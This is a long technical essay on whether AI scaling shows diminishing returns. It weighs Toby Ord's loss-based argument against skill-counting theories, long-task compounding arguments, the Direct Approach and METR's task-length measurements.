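Defenders of scaling object that diminishing returns in loss are not the same as diminishing returns in capability. Kaplan and colleagues left room for this view in their 2020 paper. They compared the loss to an economy's total output, which can grow smoothly without revealing the particular inventions behind the growth.

Ord accepts much of the objection. He told 80,000 Hours that the error score may be a bad measure and that it is unclear whether the score fundamentally matters. He was struck by how unimpressive the number that had convinced the pioneers of scaling looked. He also said that the relation between compute and the capability people feel when using the models "turned out to actually scale really quite well".

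Ord's own figures for the GPT models make the concession larger than it sounds. By his figures, training compute rose 5,000-fold, from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. For a model whose compute is split well between parameters and data, the 2020 law predicts that this increase would cut total loss by 35%, and the original Chinchilla equation predicts 16%. Neither is close to a halving. If GPT-4 is as far ahead of GPT-2 as Ord says it felt, a modest change in the loss went with a very large change in what people could do with the models.

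Ord does not assume that this will continue. In the interview he pointed to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Press reports said that its results had disappointed OpenAI, and the company released it quietly and soon announced plans to retire it. He admitted that performance is hard to measure and that some people find the model impressive. How a company announces a product is also poor evidence of how good it is. The increase in compute was also smaller than the factor of 70 he gives between earlier generations. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is only 54% of that, so even someone who expects steady returns should have expected a smaller jump.

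Steady returns can also come from a choice of scale. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong forum essay, defends one such choice. It argues that any measure that always rises with intelligence is formally valid, but that some are more informative than others. On most tests, a model's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. These curves are symmetrical and similar in width when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, but lopsided and varied in width on a linear one. The essay concludes that the logarithm of compute is the natural scale for intelligence. Its guess is that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100.

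A commenter replied that the tests produce this shape by design. Nobody releases a test that models have already mastered, and any fixed test leaves less room for improvement as scores rise, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was advancing. The essay's author answered that the logarithm is just the shortest description of the data. That is a fair reason to plot the curves that way, but it doesn't show that each tenfold increase in compute is worth as much as the last, because defining intelligence as the logarithm of compute makes those steps equal by definition.

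The essay's forecast is not especially hopeful, even though it uses a logarithmic scale. At 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which the essay predicts would run into physical limits.

### The bend in the Chinchilla curve

The grey curve that Ord points to in his remark about Chinchilla comes from a chart by Hoffmann and colleagues. It shows the lowest loss that any of their runs reached at each level of compute. The curve does bend, but if the total loss has a floor, it must bend on log-log axes even when the reducible part follows a perfect power law.

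The effect is large enough to see within the range of the experiments. For one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. In their fitted equation, the local slope of the total loss falls from 0.068 to 0.036 over that range, while the exponent for the reducible loss stays the same.

On Ord's accuracy measure, 1/L, this bend becomes a steep increase in the compute required. With a floor of 1.69 nats, 1/L can never exceed 0.592, and the compute needed to approach that value grows without limit. The same would be true of a far better training method, such as one that removed 90% of the reducible loss with every tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 2.69 nats, its loss would fall to 1.79, then 1.70, then 1.691. Its curve would bend much more sharply than Chinchilla's, so by Ord's reasoning it would scale worse, even though its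 first tenfold increase would achieve what takes about three million times the compute under the Chinchilla law.

The floor may not fully explain why the curve bends. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss into several parts and finds that only one, which it calls error-entropy, follows a power law. Error-entropy dominates the loss in small models but makes up a smaller share in large ones, so the total loss departs from a power law as models grow.

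### Revenue as a scale

In February 2026 Ord answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Most of what he defended there no longer depended on the loss, and he was neutral on whether the published laws would keep holding. By scaling he now generally meant adding chips to get more practically useful capabilities. He thought this was faltering for pretraining and would soon falter for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, though new kinds of scaling might still take over. Overall, he guessed that the boost scaling had given AI progress since 2020 would shrink by about half, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards.

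Ben West, one of the participants, asked him about a post in which OpenAI showed its compute and revenue both tripling each year. West read it as an argument that costs rise exponentially but so does the value of the models. He also asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

Companies want revenue, so it is arguably a more useful scale than the reciprocal of the loss. In reply, Ord contrasted the exponent of 0.05 for the loss with the exponent very close to 1 that OpenAI's account would require for revenue. He found it hard to believe that such a messy relation would have so neat an exponent.

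The exponents 0.05 and 1 describe different quantities, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. If revenue grew as the 20th power of Ord's measure of accuracy, a tenfold increase in compute would raise accuracy by 12% and revenue by a factor of ten. The loss curve neither rules out this relationship nor makes it likely.

Ord's other reasons are better. Revenue also depends on competition, how many new customers are left and what companies charge. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute than that the compute was producing the revenue, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. Two series that both grow quickly for a few years will match closely whatever the cause. Ord had no measurements of value to give West, so their exchange did not settle how value depends on compute, the question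 that matters most for choosing a scale.

### What stays the same on every scale

Changing the scale changes the heights of the points on a curve but not their horizontal positions. Under the 2020 law, a model with a loss of 2.37 nats takes ten times as much compute as one with a loss of 2.66, whether people describe the difference as 11%, 34% or a factor of 10¹²⁵.

The same goes for any measure that rises by equal steps on a logarithmic compute axis, such as the coding scores in Amodei's illustration. If a score goes up one point with each tenfold, starting from a training run that costs one unit, the run that gains the nth point costs

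10ⁿ − 10ⁿ⁻¹ = 9 × 10ⁿ⁻¹

units more than the run before it. Equal steps cost exponentially more, and this holds for IQ points, test scores and any other measure with that pattern.

Ord's most durable claim, made in the forum thread, is that compute scaling brings steady gains from exponentially increasing inputs, and that such growth can't continue forever. Supporters of the steady-returns reading can agree, since their view assumes the same growth in inputs. A different learning method could change how much input each gain requires, and Ord takes the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as a sign that one exists. With today's methods and no fall in the price of compute, each further point would have to be worth about ten times as much as the last for the spending to pay off equally well.

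## Asking how many skills a small drop in loss can hold

The loss is an average over every token, so a skill that affects only a few tokens barely changes it. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on working out whom a pronoun refers to, that a model without this skill gives two answers a probability of one half each, and that a model with it gives the right answer a probability of 1. Learning the skill lowers the loss on each of those tokens by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the average loss by 0.0007 nats. Under the 2020 law, going from one petaflop-day of compute to ten lowers the loss by 0.29 nats, which is enough for about 400 skills of this kind. If each skill affected only one token in a million, the same drop would be enough for about 400,000.

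This arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many skills a drop in loss could contain. Estimating the actual number requires a theory of why the loss falls as a power law and why the exponent is so small.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory that ties the exponent most directly to skills. It assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, called quanta. A quantum can be a single fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers.

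The model makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a skill or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has. Training picks skills up in order of usefulness, so those that text needs most often come first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of tokens that depend on the kth skill is

p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

In the simplest version each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on such tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n skills still pays the extra b − a on every token that needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later skills gives roughly n^(−α)/α, so

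L − a ∝ 1 / n^α

Here a is the irreducible loss, and the exponent for the loss is one less than the exponent for the frequencies. When α is small, frequencies fall off so slowly that much of the loss always comes from rare skills the network hasn't learned yet. With α = 0.1, for example, the first 1,000 skills cover 53% of the tokens, and the next 2,200 add only five percentage points.

### From compute to skills

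Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills grows in proportion to the size of the network. Barkeshli and colleagues get powers of 0.48 and 0.51 from two fits to the Chinchilla data, so the best network size grows roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best network would have √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters and skills.

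Since n grows as the square root of compute, the exponent for compute is half of α. An exponent of 0.05 means α = 0.1, and the Chinchilla refit's 0.178 means α = 0.36. The table follows a model that starts with 1,000 skills. The 0.05 column treats the whole loss as reducible, as the 2020 law does, and the 0.178 column covers only the loss above the floor.

| Tenfolds of compute | Skills | New skills from the last tenfold | Loss left, exponent 0.05 | Loss left, exponent 0.178 |
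|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3,200 | 2,200 | 89% | 66% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,800 | 79% | 44% |
| 3 | 32,000 | 22,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 68,000 | 63% | 19% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 220,000 | 56% | 13% |

With an exponent of 0.05, the number of skills grows more than 300-fold before the loss halves. The average skill added during the fifth tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 1/160 as much as the average skill added during the first.

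The factor of 3.2 follows from the assumptions that the number of skills grows with the number of parameters, and that the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute. It doesn't depend on the loss exponent, so it would be the same if that exponent were 0.5. The exponent only determines how much the new skills reduce the loss.

Data may also keep the number below 3.2. In the model, a network learns a skill only if the training text contains enough examples of it, and rarer skills need more text to reach that threshold. The number of learnable skills therefore grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of training tokens. If D also grows as the square root of compute, a tenfold increase in compute allows about 2.8 times the skills with α = 0.1 and 2.3 times with α = 0.36. Training on the same text again doesn't help, because repetition creates no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained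 Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out in deriving a joint law for parameters and data from this model.

### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input names one of 500 puzzles and supplies a string of 100 bits. The network must determine whether the three bits assigned to that puzzle contain an odd or an even number of ones. Some puzzles come up far more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. A small network's loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different point for each puzzle. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether natural text has the structure it requires.

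Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which doesn't fit the simple version of the theory. They suggest that such tokens depend on many skills at once. They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and grant that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

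In their other test on real text, they looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the power law. The Pythia models' loss fell with a parameter exponent of 0.083, so the slope of size against rank on log-log axes should be about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

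That is within the margin of error, but the margin is wide. A measurement of −1.24 ± 0.2 is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes the parameter exponents from both the 2020 study and Chinchilla. The expected slope is also questionable. Michaud and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.083 without a loss floor, although their equation describes the loss above a floor. With the floor that Barkeshli and colleagues added, the expected slope would be about −1.16, also inside the margin.

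The model does worse on the harder test of comparing exponents with each other. It implies a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. The 2020 study found a larger data exponent, 0.095 against 0.076 for parameters, while the model would give 0.071. The Chinchilla refit has a data exponent of 0.366, while the model would give 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares the assumption of discrete skills, likewise finds that the quantization model does well on the parameter exponent but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

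Even a perfect match would not settle how learning happens. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same pair of exponents from a more general theory, in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Some evidence supports sudden learning, though. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

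### Combinations of skills

Learning a skill may matter less than being able to combine it with others. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) proves a theorem about such combinations. Arora and Goyal first ask why a model's behavior changes so much when ten times the training text barely changes its loss, a puzzle close to the poor-returns reading. They answer that most of the loss is irreducible, and that the model's misunderstandings lie in the rest. With the original Chinchilla constants, going from 100 billion tokens to a trillion lowers the loss by only 0.16 nats, but this nearly halves the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

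"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" treats text as a collection of passages. Understanding each passage takes k skills, drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test that understanding. In the paper's example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen, but language models of about 2016 were split roughly evenly between the two groups. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that need the skill.

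The theorem says that when scaling halves the reducible loss, the guarantee that used to hold for single skills holds for pairs. The proof is short:

1. Join the passages two by two. A joined text counts as a failure if the model makes a serious mistake on either half, so the share of failures is at most twice what it was.
2. Halve the loss. This brings the limit on the share of failures back to where it started.
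3. Each joined text now draws on 2k random skills, which one can treat as k random pairs. The counting argument that gave the original guarantee for single skills therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs.

Another halving extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

Arora and Goyal attribute each halving of the reducible loss to scaling up by "10x", by which they mean multiplying parameters and training tokens by ten each. This takes a hundred times the compute rather than ten, somewhat more than the 50 to 90 times that the two Chinchilla fits imply. A tenfold increase in compute falls well short of halving the reducible loss, so it leaves pairs of skills with a weaker guarantee than single skills had before.

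The gain in skills could still be very large. In their illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens could then handle most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² such combinations, so the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them. Training the larger model would take three successive 100-fold increases in compute, or a million times as much in total.

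How well this result applies to real models depends on its assumptions. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions closely track the reducible loss, and they prove this only for rather artificial questions. They also assume that skills mix at random. Skills in real text are more clustered, since a page of organic chemistry requires other chemistry skills far more often than knowledge of contract law. They allow for separate clusters, but their theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each one. The guarantee covers only text like the training text, and there is no guarantee at all if, for example, the model fails on 10% of passages and each passage takes only two skills.

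The step that joins passages is also weak, because the proof counts a pair of skills as used if both occur anywhere in the joined text, even in two unrelated passages. Understanding one passage about chemistry and another about contracts would therefore count as combining skills. People usually mean something more impressive by that, such as drafting a contract for a chemical plant.

### Explanations that do without skills

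Other theories derive power laws without assuming a list of skills. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network's inputs as points in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways inputs can differ that matter for the task. The network divides this space into small regions and fits a simple linear function in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters. It cuts the error to a quarter, and the reducible loss, which grows as the square of the error, to a sixteenth. The parameter exponent is therefore 4/d. In this theory, the exponent for language is tiny because text varies in so many ways, and a bigger model approximates the same function more finely.

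The prediction did well on simple problems. When Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the exponents closely matched the measured dimensions, as did those of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The prediction did worse on language. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured 90 or more inside the smallest version of GPT-2, which would make the exponent 0.044 or less. The results still fit their weaker claim that the exponent is at least 4/d. The method for measuring dimensions is also unreliable above about 20 and usually gives too low a number, so the true mismatch may be larger.

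Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come much closer to predicting an exponent for language. Their theory uses two properties of a text. Uncertainty about the next token falls as a model takes more of the preceding text into account, with an exponent γ. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, with an exponent β. In a training set of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). More data lengthens that reach, and the loss above the floor falls as

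P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their error ranges for all eight points on WikiText and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories.

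Of these explanations, this one's predictions best match measurements, but it covers a limited case. The exponents are for data, with models large enough that size didn't limit performance, so they can't be compared with the 0.05 for compute. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models work with hundreds of thousands. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context is infeasible. The prediction is therefore not fully independent of training, although different kinds of network gave consistent values.

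Barkeshli and colleagues question whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. No point or link was much more common than the others, yet the loss followed a power law, with average exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The quantization model can't explain this result with a power law of skill frequencies, because the task has none.

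They also trained on a series of increasingly realistic texts. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real web pages. Richer structure in the text seems to go with a smaller parameter exponent, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. These are measurements without a formula to explain them, and the random-walk results depended on a careful search for good training settings.

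Scaling laws can also be derived from word frequencies, without assuming separately learned skills. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive them for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before and has limited room to represent words. Its curves closely match experiments on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, though they measure squared error rather than the usual loss. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses a longer chain of deductions, from word frequencies to vocabulary growth to the growth of a text's total information.

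### What a rarer skill is worth

Many mechanisms can produce a power law, so the curve alone can't be used to tell which one is at work. In the skill theories, a model can have an exponent of 0.05 and still learn about three times as many skills with every tenfold increase in compute, which answers one version of the poor-returns argument. But the theories give little reason to think that real models learn this way. The closest thing to a count of skills in a real language model is the grouping of 10,000 tokens from the smallest Pythia model.

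If the quantization model is right, however, the returns to compute depend on how valuable the later skills are, which the model doesn't specify. If every skill is equally valuable, total value grows 3.2 times with each tenfold increase in compute, which is faster than under the steady-returns reading. If a skill's value is proportional to its frequency in text, the gains in total value shrink along with the improvements in loss.

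Steady returns lie between these cases. For each tenfold increase in compute to add the same value, the total value of the kth skill must fall as 1/k, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows as the logarithm of n. Frequency falls somewhat faster than that, as 1/k^1.1 for an exponent of 0.05 or 1/k^1.36 for the Chinchilla refit, so rarer skills must be worth more per use. A skill ten times further down the list would have to be worth about 1.3 times as much per use with the 0.05 exponent, and 2.3 times as much with the Chinchilla refit.

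That is a modest condition, and there are reasons to think some skills meet it easily. People pay more for a diagnosis of a rare disease than for correct spelling, and some writers hold that the last fractions of the loss contain the hardest reasoning. But a list of rare skills would also include knowing the results of forgotten football matches and the standard footer of some company's web pages, which are worth almost nothing. No theory here predicts the mix of valuable and worthless skills, or whether it becomes more or less valuable further down the list.

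How often a skill appears in web text is also a poor guide to how often people need it at work, and developers can change how often it appears in training data. Arora and Goyal note that developers now train on carefully weighted mixtures that can include code, mathematics and synthetic text. In the quantization model, adding text that requires a skill moves it up the order in which skills are learned, so a model could learn a valuable skill many tenfold increases in compute earlier than the skill's frequency in web text would suggest.

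## Working out whether small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks

Counting skills doesn't tell us how much the rarer ones are worth. Another defence of scaling avoids that question by looking at long tasks, in which one mistake can spoil hours of work. A model that makes half as many mistakes can get about twice as far before its first one, so an improvement that barely shows on a short test might matter a great deal on a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests make progress falsely appear to be slowing, and that more spending on compute might be worth its cost despite diminishing returns in the loss.

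### From accuracy per step to length of task

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes with success rate s has the length H for which p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
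|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete at 50% success, from 69 steps to 138. Another quarter of a percentage point doubles it again, and each further doubling takes half the accuracy gain of the one before. When p is close to one, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so H at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Requiring a higher success rate shortens every task by the same factor, so halving the error rate still doubles the length.

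The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula supports pessimism just as well, because a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of finishing 1,000.

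### What happened when models added up numbers

To see how models behave over many steps, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues chose not to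 fit a scaling law, however, because they had at most four model sizes in each family.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

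"Thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have the problem. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of 99.99% per step and Claude's to 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step corresponds to a fivefold difference in task length.

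That task illustrates compounding well, but it is artificial. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. A long sum can also be split among many workers who add up their parts at the same time, while debugging a large program can hardly be divided that way.

### Putting the exponent into the formula

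Nothing in the formula depends on compute. Anyone who wants to use it to defend scaling has to assume how fast the error rate falls as compute grows, and the obvious assumption is that it falls like the loss. If the error rate is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, then

H ∝ 1 / error rate ∝ C^0.05

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the length of task a model can finish half the time by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. If the model gets 99% of steps right, the increase raises its accuracy to 99.11% and the task length from 69 steps to 77. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, which doubles the length to 138 steps, takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

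Compounding therefore does not justify the steady-returns reading. Under this assumption, task length is proportional to the reciprocal of the loss, which is the measure of accuracy that Ord used to argue for poor returns. The complaint that the gains fade no longer applies, since successive tenfold increases in compute add 8, 9 and 11 steps. But five such increases lengthen the model's task only from 69 steps to 123.

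Sinha and colleagues write that small gains in accuracy can compound into "exponential improvements" in task length. Length grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. The gains from those halvings look like diminishing returns in percentage points (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), but a power law with an exponent of 0.05 reduces error far more slowly. An argument from "the loss is flattening" to "task length is exploding" is incomplete without evidence that errors halve that regularly.

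The total loss is also a strange stand-in for an error rate. If each token counted as a step and any token other than the actual one counted as a mistake, p would be e^(−L), and the horizon H at 50% success would be 0.69/L, or about a quarter of a token for a model with a loss of 2.66 nats. Most of that loss is irreducible, so the reducible part is a better stand-in.

### How long a text can pass for human

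In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) related the reducible loss to long tasks using a method they developed for Epoch AI, called the Direct Approach. They asked how much text a judge would have to read to be confident whether a person or a model had written it. They reasoned that if a model can write something as long as a scientific paper without the judge being able to tell, it must be at least about as competent as the people who write such papers.

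The derivation takes three steps.

1. Give an ideal judge the exact probabilities that a human writer and the model assign to every token. On human text, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards "human" by L − E nats on average, because the reducible loss is the average difference between the two log-probabilities.
2. Start from even odds. Being 90% confident means reaching odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2, nats of evidence.
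3. Allow for human judges, who overlook most of the evidence, by multiplying by a "slowdown" factor.

The number of tokens that the judge needs is then roughly

K ≈ slowdown × 2.2 / (L − E)

With the original Chinchilla constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 nats above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about ten tokens. Epoch's staff guessed that a human expert would probably need between 10 and 289 times as many. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 53, which would mean some 500 tokens, or about a page.

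Since K is proportional to 1/(L − E), it grows as C^0.154, and a tenfold increase in compute makes the text about 1.4 times as long. The relationship between K and compute is a straight line only on the log-log axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, though they call it linear. The middle of their staff's guesses for the length that transformative AI would require is about 21,000 tokens, roughly 40 times what Chinchilla could manage in this example. Reaching that length would take about 30 billion times Chinchilla's compute. With the constants from the refit that Besiroglu later worked on, it would take about 150 million times, so a modest correction to the loss curve changes the estimate by a factor of 200.

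Barnett and Besiroglu offer such figures only as a loose upper limit, because a model can be very good at a task without imitating humans, as Go programs are, while perfect imitation would also require reproducing people's quirks and errors. They also acknowledge that no one had tested the method, that the slowdown might vary by type of text, and that choosing the required length was extremely speculative. The Direct Approach improves on the simple compounding argument by using the right part of the loss, but it still gives a power well below one.

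### METR's measurements of task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, directly measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

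METR's first published trend, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. Growth has since been faster. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, so the increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 was 180-fold in about three years.

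The recent figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. According to Understanding AI, METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

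The figures for how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured these times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the full set of 228 tasks lack a valid measurement. They also found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as half-hour tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

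For a comparison with scaling exponents, the growth rate of the time horizon matters more than its level, because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the rate. The rate seems fairly solid within METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test for the bias that could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

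It is much less clear whether other work follows the same trend. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

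METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on some tasks, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of them useful.

### Whether models fail at a constant rate

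The step formula has a counterpart for METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

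success rate = 0.5^(t / H)

In the essay, he suggested that a long task may consist of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. For a model with a twelve-hour horizon, the formula predicts 80% success on tasks of about four hours and 99% on tasks of ten minutes.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

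success rate = 0.5^((t / H)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values near 0.6 for every model and 0.37 for humans. Models therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. With k = 0.6, the model with a twelve-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to about 37 seconds. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a task length about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, though much useful work needs that reliability.

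Differences between tasks could explain part of the falling rate. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model is suited to only some tasks, most of the early failures come from the others, so the remaining attempts are mostly at tasks it can do.

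A falling failure rate also makes compounding stronger. With k = 0.6, halving the failure rate at every point in the task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, instead of 2. The exponent for task length becomes 0.05/0.6, or 0.083, and doubling the length takes about 4,100 times the compute instead of a million. Even so, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 21% to the length.

### The exponent behind the growth in horizons

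METR's trend can be turned into an exponent by crediting all of the growth to training compute. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/7), or 3.3, each year. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, the exponent is

ln 3.3 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.8

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for task length | Length gained per tenfold | Compute needed to double the length | Doubling time if compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
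|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall like total loss, constant failure rate | 0.05 | 1.12 times | 1,000,000 times | 9 years |
| Errors fall like total loss, k = 0.6 | 0.083 | 1.2 times | 4,100 times | 5.5 years |
| Direct Approach | 0.154 | 1.4 times | 90 times | 3 years |
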